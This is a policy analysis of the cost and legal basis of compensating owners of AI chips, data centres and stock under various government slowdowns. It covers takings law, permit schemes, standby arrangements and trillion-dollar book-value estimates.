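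If a court had found the order unlawful, the usual remedy would have been cancellation, not compensation for the resulting losses. For an AI company, cancellation may be worth more than a takings claim that takes years to resolve.

### Taking half of the companies' stock

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much clearer case of confiscation. His bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would make the biggest AI developers pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026). The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. Sanders argues that the companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth.

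The law professor Ilya Somin calls Bernie Sanders' plan to take half of AI firms' stock unconstitutional in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*. He argues that stock is private property, so taking half of it is a taking, just as taking half of a house would be. Calling the transfer a tax makes no difference, in his view, because a government could otherwise seize almost anything by calling it a tax. He thinks companies that used creative work illegally should face lawsuits for damages.

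The best defense of Sanders's plan is that courts do not treat taxes as takings, and some taxes are very high. But Sanders wants the shares largely for the control they bring, so his plan looks much more like a seizure than an ordinary tax does. A tax payable in cash would be harder to challenge under the Takings Clause, though it might violate the Constitution's separate limits on federal taxes. If the government had to pay for the stock, half of Anthropic alone would cost about $480 billion at its May 2026 valuation.

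Somin accepts that there are legitimate arguments for restricting some dangerous uses of AI, and contrasts such restrictions with taking over the companies. A ban on large training runs could count as such a restriction rather than a takeover, even if it cost shareholders more than Sanders's plan would.

### Claims by foreign owners

Foreign owners can also use the Takings Clause, and some could bring treaty claims as well, as Vattenfall did against Germany. Many of the largest foreign investors in US technology could not bring treaty claims, because neither China nor Japan has a treaty that lets its investors do so against the United States. South Korea has one, which could matter for its chip makers' American factories. But recent US treaties generally don't require compensation for non-discriminatory rules that protect public welfare, except in rare cases, and they have broad national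 security exceptions.

The risk may be greater for other countries that host American-owned data centres. If such a country closed these sites but spared its own companies' facilities, the owners could claim discrimination as well as expropriation, provided a treaty covered their investment.

### Where payment is a political choice

A contract can also oblige the US government to pay. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators promised healthy institutions favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government was liable for breaking its promise. A contract that guaranteed licensed data centres a fixed period of operation could create a similar liability.

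Mark (2025) argues in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that a licensing law must clearly define when developers gain a legal interest in their models. Clear limits from the start would also make it harder for a company to argue later that it had expected permanent permission.

A government would therefore legally have to pay owners if it took over chips or company stock, and usually if it broke a contract. It would probably also have to pay if it published a valuable trade secret it had promised to keep. Paying owners for losses from a general ban on training or a cap on chip sales would be mostly a political choice.

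Taking over chips and running them under public control could cost a government far more in compensation than a rule that leaves owners with idle machines, so it has a financial incentive to choose the rule. If it wanted the chips working under public control, it could offer owners continued income from them instead of buying them. Even where it owed nothing, it might pay owners to avoid years of lawsuits, as Germany did with its lignite companies.

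## What would have to be bought for AI development to slow?

US law would leave much of the payment to political choice, so a government could also choose what to buy. Buying the wrong thing would do very little to slow AI development. An owner who accepts money to close a German coal plant can't easily build another, because a new plant takes years and German law now bans almost all of them. By contrast, an AI company could spend its compensation on new chips within months.

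It would also get more for its money. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so after two years the same amount sells for half the original price. In the first section's example, the data centre's book value after two years was two thirds of its cost. A government that bought two-year-old chips at book value would therefore give the owner enough to buy about a third more computing power than it had removed. Rivals who received nothing could expand too, a problem economists have studied most closely for fossil fuels.

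### How "Buy Coal!" stops others from expanding

*Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad 2012) considers a group of countries that wants to cut the world's carbon emissions when other countries won't help. If the group burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If it mines less, the price rises and other countries mine more. Economists call both effects leakage. Most estimates it cites put leakage at 5 to 25 percent of the group's cuts. One long-run estimate, which let firms enter and leave the market, goes as high as 130 percent, in which case the policy would increase emissions.

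In the model, the leakage from a cut in mining depends on how people abroad respond to a higher price:

**share of the cut that leaks away = S ÷ (S + D)**

S is the extra fuel that foreign producers supply when the price rises by one dollar, and D is how much less fuel foreign users buy. If producers supply 3 million tonnes more and users buy 2 million tonnes less, the extra foreign production replaces 60 percent of any cut in supply.

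Harstad's solution is to reduce S to zero by buying certain foreign deposits and leaving them in the ground. Suppose coal sells for $100 a tonne and burning a tonne does $30 of harm to the group. A foreign mine with costs of $95 a tonne earns $5 a tonne, so its owner would sell the right to mine cheaply, and the group would avoid $30 of harm a tonne. A mine with costs of $50 a tonne earns $50 a tonne, which is more than the harm it does, so the group should not buy it.

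Suppose the group buys every foreign deposit that would cost between $75 and $105 a tonne to mine. Foreign owners keep the cheaper deposits, which they were already mining, and the more expensive ones, which would lose money. The group can then close some of its own mines and let the price rise to $105 without anyone abroad opening a new one. Harstad proves that once countries have made every such trade that benefits both sides, emissions are the same as they would be under full cooperation.

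Little of this applies to chips. The world's coal deposits are fixed, but factories keep making chips, so someone who bought every available chip this year would face new supply next year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months.

In Harstad's basic model, every tonne of coal does the same harm, so the group can start with the least profitable coal, which is the cheapest to buy. The least profitable AI chips are old ones that do small jobs, while the newest chips earn the most and do the most to advance AI. A government that followed Harstad's advice literally would buy obsolete hardware and barely slow AI development.

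Higher compute prices would also encourage companies to find algorithms that need less compute, which would weaken a slowdown by letting each remaining chip do more. Higher fuel prices have the opposite effect, because they encourage countries to invest in wind turbines, which cuts emissions further. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes rewarding algorithmic efficiency to help smaller companies and the environment. Nobody can buy up an algorithm as they could a coal seam, because other people can copy it or discover it for themselves.

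Part of Harstad's reasoning still applies to AI. Regulating fuel where it is extracted is simpler than regulating everyone who burns it, because there are fewer places to monitor. Only a few companies can design leading AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the production of new chips is the closest equivalent in AI to a coal deposit.

### Five things a payment could buy

| What the payment buys | What slows | What leaks away | How to check | Can it be undone? |
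|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of chips | Training and running of models | Owners and rivals buy new chips | Inspectors watch and match serial numbers | Only by making new chips |
| Standby | The same, while the chips are off | The same | Power meters, seals, visits | Within days |
| A restriction on use | Training of bigger models | Better algorithms, secret training | Constant monitoring of what the chips compute | Almost at once |
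| Research activity | New algorithms and models | Researchers change jobs, ideas spread | Interviews, whistleblowers, records of compute use | Partly, though teams scatter |
| The right to build more | Growth in compute | Factories outside the scheme, better algorithms | Counting chips at a few factories | Quickly on paper, slowly in practice |

Destroying chips would delay AI development only briefly if factories kept making more. In the Plan A scenario, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. At that pace, destroying half of all chips would set the total back by about five months, and destroying 90 percent by about 17 months. Any chips that escaped destruction would also become more valuable, because a secret project using them would face less competition.

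Keeping chips on standby costs the owner nearly as much as retiring them permanently, since chips go out of date whether or not they run. Standby lets the government restart the chips if a rival breaks an agreement, but the danger is that it could also restart them because it has lost patience.

Forethought compares compute that accumulates during a pause to dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. Plan A lets compute grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so by that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, such a burst would be about 25 times faster than if nobody had paused. Forethought leans towards keeping the amount of hardware constant at first, because a government can add chips later but will struggle to persuade anyone to destroy valuable ones. Standby payments should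 therefore be conditional on the owner buying no more chips in the meantime.

### Germany's paid standby

The closest precedent for a paid pause is the reserve that Germany created for old lignite plants several years before its coal exit law. In 2015 the economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, proposed a charge on emissions from old coal plants. After protests from mining unions and power companies, the government instead agreed to pay the owners of eight lignite units to take them off the market. RWE owned five of them, Vattenfall two and the mining company Mibrag one.

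The units had 2.7 GW of capacity, about 13 percent of the country's lignite total, and entered the reserve in stages between October 2016 and October 2019. Each had to stay there for four years and then close for good. Until then, its owner had to be able to make it ready within ten days if the grid operators asked, and bring it to full power about a day later.

The owners were due to receive about €230 million a year for seven years, or €1.6 billion in total, mainly to replace the profits they would have made from selling electricity. That is roughly €590 million per GW, about nine times the average price in Germany's first hard-coal auction.

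Critics called the reserve a reward for closing plants that would soon have closed anyway, since most of the units dated from the 1960s and 1970s. They also pointed out that the ten days' notice the units needed was too long for most power shortages. The grid operators never called on the units before the 2022 energy crisis. That October, the government let the five units still in the reserve return to the market to save gas, and they closed at the end of March 2024.

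Germany was able to reverse the standby during a gas shortage that nobody had planned for. But the standby was in effect a slow, paid closure, and a standby for AI chips would probably become one too unless it was short, because a chip would have little value left to protect after four years switched off.

### Letting owners keep their chips

A government could pay owners to accept limits on how their chips are used, and let them keep the chips. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach, but without the payment. According to notes on the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, governments would not need to own any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, while inspectors checked that they did only permitted work, such as running old models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely,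 as cloud customers already do.

A payment would then buy only the right to train large models. Conservation groups make a similar deal when they pay farmers never to build on land they can still farm. The price could be low if customers want all the capacity they can get.

This cheaper approach is much harder to verify. Inspectors could easily see whether a chip was switched off, but they would have to work out what a running chip was computing. They would also have to find the chips. MIRI thinks data centres with 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent, are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The treaty's limit of 16 is low because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, even if it ran efficiently the whole time.

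Governments could declare and monitor the largest sites within ten days and the next largest within another 30, then move on to smaller ones. This order would suit inspectors, but it would give owners of small clusters time to hide them. Chips with secure built-in controls would make monitoring easier, but MIRI expects them to take another two to five years to develop, so inspectors would need physical access for now.

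Even perfect monitoring would not stop algorithms from improving. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not by itself pause AI development, because companies would still find better data and methods.

### Can a government buy research?

Paying companies to stop their research would close that gap in principle. But if a developer took the money and shut its research team, the researchers could take what they know to a competitor. California, where most leading US developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that would stop them. The government would therefore also need a general ban on the research. Scher and colleagues include one in their treaty and would enforce it partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Payments would then only make the ban easier for companies to accept.

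Research may become easier to control as AI systems do more of it, because it will depend more on chips that inspectors can find. The AI Futures Project has suggested controlling research by limiting how companies divide their compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has also proposed a simpler split of 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Either version would leave compute owners with few losses to compensate.

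Plan A would let research continue but make companies publish it, so that nobody could gain much by racing ahead in secret. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that its policies, especially this one, would cut AI companies' profits dramatically compared with an unrestricted race. Publication can't be undone, and if governments had to compensate companies for it, it could be the most expensive part of the plan, because US law protects trade secrets better than it protects the right to train a model.

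### Paying owners with permits

Plan A also limits the growth of compute through tradable permits. A government sets the number of new AI chips for the year and issues one permit for each. Companies that want more chips can buy permits from companies that want fewer.

Suppose a chip costs $40,000, the government issues permits for one million new chips a year, and at that limit companies would pay $60,000 for each chip. A permit would then sell for about $20,000, and all the permits together would be worth $20 billion a year. If the government auctioned the permits, it would collect that money. If it gave them to existing owners in proportion to the chips they had, a company with 20 percent of those chips would receive permits worth $4 billion, whether it used or sold them.

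Free permits would thus compensate incumbents without any public spending. That could matter a lot in the United States. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises Plan A for treating the country as if the president ran everything, when private companies own the data centres, courts rule on property claims and Congress controls spending. Free permits would still need a law, but Congress would not have to approve billions of dollars for technology companies.

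Giving the permits away would still cost the public money, because customers would pay more for compute and the government would forgo $20 billion a year in auction revenue. Under Plan A, governments auction the permits and use the proceeds for a dividend to citizens, according to Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. A government could also give away some permits and auction the rest. If the restrictions cost owners $5 billion a year, giving away a quarter of the permits would cover their loss.

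Giving away all the permits would probably overpay owners. A cap makes their existing chips more valuable, so some owners would gain even without free permits. In the early years of the EU carbon market, power companies received most of their permits free, charged customers for their value anyway, and made large windfall profits. Séb Krier, the critic whom the AI Futures Project was answering, objects to Plan A's "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because the government limits supply. His objection is much stronger if incumbents keep those profits than if citizens receive them.

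Permits also could not compensate owners under the strictest slowdown, because a government that allowed no new chips would have no permits to give away.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes permits for the compute used in high-stakes training runs, which would restrict the use of compute as well as its growth. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. If every developer were safe enough to need only 80 permits for 100 units of compute, 100 permits would allow 125 units. The regulator would have to keep reducing the number of permits, or safer companies would train with more compute than the cap was meant to allow.

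### Turning data centres into a public cloud

In *After the AI Crash*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) proposes another use for stranded data centres if the market crashes. A crash could bankrupt many neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) and companies that exist only to own a particular data centre. Public bodies could then buy sites at steep discounts, some at court-ordered auctions, and run a public cloud alongside the commercial ones. Research centres such as the national laboratories, which already run computers for scientists, could manage the sites. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies and warns public bidders not to push up prices.

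The main attraction of buying sites after a crash is the low price, which the government couldn't fairly get if it caused the crash through a deliberate slowdown. When the market crashes on its own, the sites have already lost much of their value, and the government can fairly pay what they are still worth. But if the government's own rule caused the collapse, it should pay what the sites were worth before anyone expected the rule.

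A public cloud might not slow AI development either, because researchers could use chips that would otherwise stand idle to find better algorithms. To prevent this, the government would have to limit the chips to uses such as running existing models, safety research and weather forecasting. It would at least know how its own chips were being used, but a rival government might not be reassured, since it would have more reason to suspect a state laboratory than a commercial data centre.

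Renting would suit a temporary pause better than buying, because the government would pay only for the years it needed and the owner would get the site back. Ramzanali mentions a proposal under which companies would lease spare compute to government systems, and Harstad notes that a lease may be enough for coal deposits.

### Owners abroad, resale and rivals

A government can pay compute owners in any country, but it can enforce a slowdown only where its laws apply. The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. If the United States paid domestic owners to switch off half of their compute and no other country did the same, China's share of the compute still running would rise from 15 to 24 percent.

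A ban on large training runs in the United States would reduce demand for chips and make them cheaper elsewhere, just as burning less coal in one country makes coal cheaper for others. An owner paid to stop training could also sell the chips to a foreign company that had made no such agreement. To prevent this, the restriction would have to apply to the chips no matter who owned them.

Plan A would require government permission for every resale. According to Astral Codex Ten, US rules from January 2026 already require chip makers to verify their customers, and their customers' customers, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

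Foreign companies' data centres in the United States would be easier to include than American-owned sites abroad, because the government could apply the same rules and payment terms to them as to American companies' domestic sites. The United States could order an American company to stop operating a site abroad, but the host country might take over the site and keep it running.

Harstad proposes that the group buy from owners in countries that refuse to join. In his model, though, a country that imports fuel may refuse to sell even a poor deposit, because the sale would raise the price of its imports. Many countries import AI compute and may refuse to sell for the same reason. Harstad also assumes that countries outside the group want only cheap fuel and profits. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would demand far more for its chips than they could earn.

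If China neither sold its AI compute nor stopped developing AI, American taxpayers would be buying a short delay. Scher and colleagues think a US pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Kokotajlo, who is more hopeful, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow down too. His argument is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but it would become less so as they caught up, because they would have less to copy.

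A payment that persuaded other countries to join would probably be in kind rather than in cash. *Introducing Plan A* describes offering them data centres on their own territory, access to the best AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates. China would also get an enforced tie in a race it is losing, which it might value more than these benefits.

Until the main rivals have joined the agreement, a government has good reason to pay owners to keep their chips on standby rather than destroy them. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a site for them. If it built as fast as anyone has so far, the members would have about four months to respond. They could restart chips kept in working order well within that time, but if they had paid to have those chips destroyed, they would have to start building too.

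## What would it cost to compensate owners of AI compute?

Compensating owners for shutting down all AI compute worldwide would cost about $1.3 trillion at book value. Compensating them for a ban on large training runs would cost perhaps a fifth as much, and a cap on new chips could make the owners of existing chips richer. Nobody publishes these totals, so they are calculated here from public data and several assumptions. Different assumptions could easily halve or double them.

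### The book value of AI hardware

Three numbers are enough to roughly estimate the book value of the world's AI hardware: owners' current annual spending on hardware (I), how fast that spending has grown (g), and how many years owners take to write hardware off (L).

**book value = I × [1/g − (1 − e^(−gL)) / (g²L)]**

The formula assumes steady growth, so the rate of spending t years ago was I × e^(−gt), where e is about 2.718. Growth compounds continuously, so g = 0.5 means that spending rises by 65 percent a year. Hardware that is t years old has lost a share t/L of its cost. Adding up the remaining value of all past purchases gives the formula. I/g is the original cost of everything owners have ever bought, and the rest of the formula subtracts depreciation.

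If owners now spend $500 billion a year on hardware (I), their spending has grown at a continuous rate of 50% a year (g), and they write hardware off over six years (L), then they have bought $1 trillion of hardware and written off $317 billion, which leaves $683 billion. If they write hardware off over three years instead, $482 billion is left.

Spending has already passed $500 billion a year. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in the three months to 25 October 2026, or about $430 billion a year at that pace. Total spending also includes other companies' chips and the servers that other manufacturers build around the chips. Broadcom, for example, shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This calculation sets I at $600 billion.

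The $600 billion figure for hardware can be checked against total AI investment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at close to $1 trillion a year, including buildings, which would make hardware 60 percent of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that Nvidia's server racks make up most of the cost of a modern AI data centre, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts computing equipment at a large majority. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts compute hardware at only 35 to 40 percent. That can't be the share for all hardware, because 35 to 40 percent of total investment would be less than Nvidia's sales alone.

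Growth estimates vary more. Fortune (2026) reports that the four biggest cloud companies spent just over $200 billion on long-lived assets in 2024 and were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, a rise of about 85 percent a year. Epoch AI uses 70 percent for the same kind of spending, while Nvidia's data-centre sales rose by 110 percent in the past year. A growth rate of g = 0.6, or 82 percent a year, is within this range.

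With these inputs and a six-year life, the world's AI hardware has a book value of about $730 billion. The formula's assumption of steady growth seems to have little effect on the estimate. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's data-centre revenue for each fiscal year since 2022. Depreciating each year's sales separately, and assuming steady growth for the most recent quarters, gives about $510 billion for Nvidia's equipment, compared with about $520 billion from the formula.

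### How long does an AI chip last?

The six-year life is the most disputed input. In 2025 Alphabet wrote off its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five. A longer life spreads the cost over more years and makes each year's profit look better. Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, accused big technology companies in 2025 of inflating their profits by writing off AI chips too slowly, as 정 recalls in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026).

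*Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) assumes that an owner keeps a chip for four years, and treats this as the honest accounting period. The length of this period matters a great deal to owners because the paper estimates that recovering the price of the equipment makes up 87 percent of the cost of running AI models.

Rental prices have so far favoured the companies. On one trading platform, the price of Nvidia's H100 chip rose 22 percent in a month, to $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, even though the chip came out in 2022 and should be cheap to rent by now. It still rented for about 70 percent as much as its successor, the H200, and half as much as the newer B200.

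The main cause seems to have been a shortage of newer chips, so that doesn't prove a long life. An H100 may run for ten years and still become worthless after five if its owner could use the same electricity to run something much better. By late November the shortage looked less likely to last, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. But rental prices were mixed in the week to 28 November, when the B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour and the B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

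Fortunately for anyone who has to estimate the bill, the dispute matters less than it seems to.

| Years to write off | Book value of AI hardware |
|---|---|
| 6 | $730 billion |
| 5 | $683 billion |
| 4 | $621 billion |
| 3 | $536 billion |

Halving the hardware's life from six years to three lowers the compensation bill by only 27 percent, compared with about 45 percent in an industry that grew by 10 percent a year. The reduction is smaller for AI because most of its hardware is nearly new. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if chips lasted forever.

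### Buildings and power

If $600 billion of the $1 trillion that companies invest each year goes to hardware, the other $400 billion goes to buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and on-site power, which last much longer than chips. With a 20-year life and the same growth rate, the formula gives them a book value of about $610 billion.

Some of that value would survive closure. A factory or an ordinary data centre could use a warehouse with a large power connection, although AI companies bid the most for such sites today and their demand would be gone. If we assume half the value survives, the loss is about $305 billion. This figure excludes utilities' power plants and lines, because electricity customers bear their cost.

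Company accounts suggest that the total is about right. The formula implies that owners worldwide had spent about $1.3 trillion on AI hardware and buildings by the end of June 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone had invested $1.1 trillion from 2023 to that date, according to Deep News' *Tech Titans Surpass $1 Trillion in Total AI Investment*. That figure includes some spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but it leaves out Oracle, xAI, the smaller cloud companies and every owner in China. If anything, the estimate may be a little low.

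### Why the $3 trillion in commitments is not the bill

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in future, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). It would be a mistake to treat this much larger figure as the cost of compensation or to add it to the book value above.

Most of the money would pay for things that don't exist yet. About $1.3 trillion is rent on leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, including equipment and energy. If a slowdown cancels a building before construction starts, the landlord loses the expected profit but avoids the construction cost. The rent is also worth less today than its total because it would be paid over many years. If paid evenly over 20 years and discounted at 10 percent,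 $1.3 trillion is worth about $550 billion today.

Stanciuc notes that the count includes spending unrelated to AI compute, such as hardware for Meta's consumer devices and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. The companies report their commitments differently, so outsiders can't subtract these items exactly.

The same asset can also appear in several companies' figures. Suppose a property developer borrows $3 billion to construct a $4 billion building. A cloud company promises $8 billion in rent over 20 years and orders $6 billion of chips to put inside, and an AI developer promises the cloud company $12 billion to use them. Adding these numbers gives $33 billion for a site that cost $10 billion.

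Chains like this are common. Suppliers and data-centre developers borrow against the big companies' promises and build before those companies have paid anything, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). At the other end of the chain, IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies hold. That trillion partly overlaps with the cloud companies' own commitments, because both cover some of the same data centres.

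Adding leases that have already started could also count the same assets twice. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) compared $1.09 trillion of future rent under leases that had not begun with about $285 billion of lease debts already on the companies' balance sheets. The estimate above already includes the buildings behind that $285 billion, as their landlords' assets.

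Cancelling contracts would still cost something, because suppliers have ordered materials and landlords have bought land and hired builders. This calculation assumes a loss of 10 percent of $3 trillion, or $300 billion. No data supports exactly 10 percent, and each additional 10 percentage points would add $300 billion.

### Three kinds of slowdown

The table applies these figures to three cases. The US column shows the loss to the United States if it bears 72 percent of the total, the share of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI estimates has gone there since 2022. The last column shows the yearly cost of repaying the US part over 20 years at 4 percent interest.

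| Loss at book value ($ billion) | Hardware | Buildings and power | Contracts | World total | US part | US cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure | 730 | 305 | 300 | 1,335 | 961 | 71 |
| Ban on large training runs | 183 | 0 | 75 | 258 | 186 | 14 |
| Half as many new chips | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 108 | 8 |

Full closure would switch off every AI chip in the world, including those used to choose advertisements, recommend videos and run models for hospitals. It is an upper limit that even MIRI's treaty doesn't approach. The calculation also assumes that nobody is allowed to buy the used chips. Owners would lose much less if they could sell them abroad.

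A ban on large training runs would affect only part of the stock of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the other four split theirs similarly, the five together used at most a quarter of the world's AI compute for research and training.

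The share a ban would actually affect could be much lower. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models it released, and a ban on only the biggest training runs would leave many experiments legal. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than everyone else, so the five developers' share has probably risen since.

The freed chips could run existing models, but they would push down rents. A simple way to estimate the effect is to assume that rents move with the amount of compute available to customers:

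**new rent ÷ old rent = (old supply ÷ new supply)^(1/ε)**

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. A price cut of 1 percent raises use by about 1 percent if ε is 1 and by about 2 percent if ε is 2. Moving the quarter of chips used for research into ordinary service raises the supply of chips for that service by a third. Rents then fall by 25 percent if ε is 1 and by 13 percent if it is 2. On $730 billion of hardware, that is a loss of $183 billion or $98 billion, respectively.

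The table uses the higher figure, which also equals the loss if the freed chips became worthless and rents didn't change. That figure probably overstates what a government would pay. Most of the loss would fall on owners who never trained a large model and whose machines were still running, and governments rarely compensate companies for a general fall in prices. Paying only for stranded clusters could cost far less.

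### Why a cap can make existing chips more valuable

A cap on new chips lets current owners keep theirs and protects them from competition. AI chips normally lose value because better ones arrive in huge numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year for which it has figures. At that pace, 100 units of compute would become 260 in a year, or 180 if a government let companies buy only half as many new chips.

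By the formula for rents, compute would then cost 20 percent (ε = 2) to 44 percent (ε = 1) more than without the cap. Today's hardware will have a book value of about $570 billion by then. If its market value is about the same and the higher rents last, its owners gain roughly $110 billion to $250 billion. Their chips would also stay useful for longer, so even an assumed life of six years could be too short.

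Combining a cap with a ban on large training runs may still leave owners better off. Suppose a government bans all new chips and moves the research compute into ordinary service. After a year, customers would have 100 units of compute, compared with 195 (75 percent of 260) without the rules, and rents would be 40 to 95 percent higher. This assumes customers would want the existing models as much as better ones, which is doubtful because much of the recent growth in demand came from models that could suddenly do more.

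The losers from a cap are the companies that make chips and those that must rent them. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. If its data-centre sales fell by half, it would lose about $160 billion of gross profit a year. It could offset little of that by cutting operating expenses, which are only $9.2 billion a quarter. To make up the loss by raising prices, it would have to charge about 75 percent more per chip. Tradable permits would make that harder because permit holders would collect the scarcity value.

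Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) that its commitments to suppliers and customers together reached $540 billion. If Nvidia's sales halved and suppliers held it to half of the $390 billion, the loss could reach $195 billion. That is more than the table's figure for all cancelled contracts, although suppliers could sell some of the memory or factory space to other customers.

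A cap would cost companies less if it delayed data centres under construction than if it idled ones already running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt US site and found that opening a year late would cost it about $540 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. The cost is limited because the revenue comes later instead of disappearing, and because the expensive chips usually arrive near the end of construction. Once running, the same site initially brings in nearly $200 million a month, so leaving it idle for a year would cost more than $2 billion. A government that wants to keep compensation low should therefore stop chips before they reach the data centre.

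Many large companies would both gain and lose from a cap. Microsoft's existing chips, for example, would become more valuable, while some of its unfinished buildings would stay empty. It would make sense to pay each company only for its losses minus its gains, which could be close to nothing for the biggest cloud companies.

### Paying market value, lost profits or share prices

Compensating owners at book value is one of the cheaper options while compute is scarce. The 100-megawatt site in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model is worth about $10 billion over its life. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts the cost of a site ten times as large at $35 billion to $60 billion, so the smaller one might cost $3.5 billion to $6 billion to build. A new site would then be worth about twice what it cost to build.

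*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* found an even more favourable return: renting out a rack of 72 Nvidia chips for a year, without a long contract, brought in more than the cost of buying the rack and running it for that year. Few owners can rent out all their chips at those prices, but this return helps explain why they keep buying more.

If all AI data centres were worth twice their book value, compensation for a full closure would rise from about $1 trillion to $2.4 trillion, before any payment for contracts. They could also be worth less than book value if the reported oversupply is the start of a slump. Even the current rental price is uncertain. In mid-October an hour of H100 time cost $2.74 in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If running the chip costs 80 cents an hour,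 the owner earns 41 percent more after that cost at the advertised price. A law that promised market value would therefore have to specify which price index to use.

| What the government pays for in a full closure | World bill | Yearly cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Book value, hardware written off over 3 years | $0.8 trillion | $62 billion |
| Book value, hardware written off over 6 years | $1.0 trillion | $76 billion |
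| Market value at twice book value | $2.4 trillion | $175 billion |
| Market value plus three years of Nvidia's profits | $3.3 trillion | $243 billion |
| A stock-market loss on the scale of the dot-com crash | $20 trillion | $1,470 billion |

Compensating for forgone profit would add companies that own few chips, such as Nvidia. Nvidia earned $77.5 billion in operating income in its latest quarter, which comes to $930 billion over three years with no growth. It expects to grow about 75 percent in its next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), and would surely argue that compensation should include that growth. AI developers' claims for future models would add to the total.

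Basing compensation on share prices gives the largest figure. Ramzanali cites an estimate that an AI crash as severe as the dot-com crash could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. The seven biggest technology companies, all of which now depend on the AI boom, made up 35 percent of the US stock market in late 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic was valued at about $960 billion, more than the book value of all the AI hardware in the world, although it owns almost none of that hardware.

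Share prices are so high because investors hope to profit from AI that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, and investors see a 30 percent chance that much better models will soon raise this to $100 billion. Its expected profit is $37 billion a year. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the company is worth about $460 billion, but without the better models it would be worth only $125 billion. A slowdown that ruled them out would cost shareholders about $340 billion, even if every data centre stayed open.

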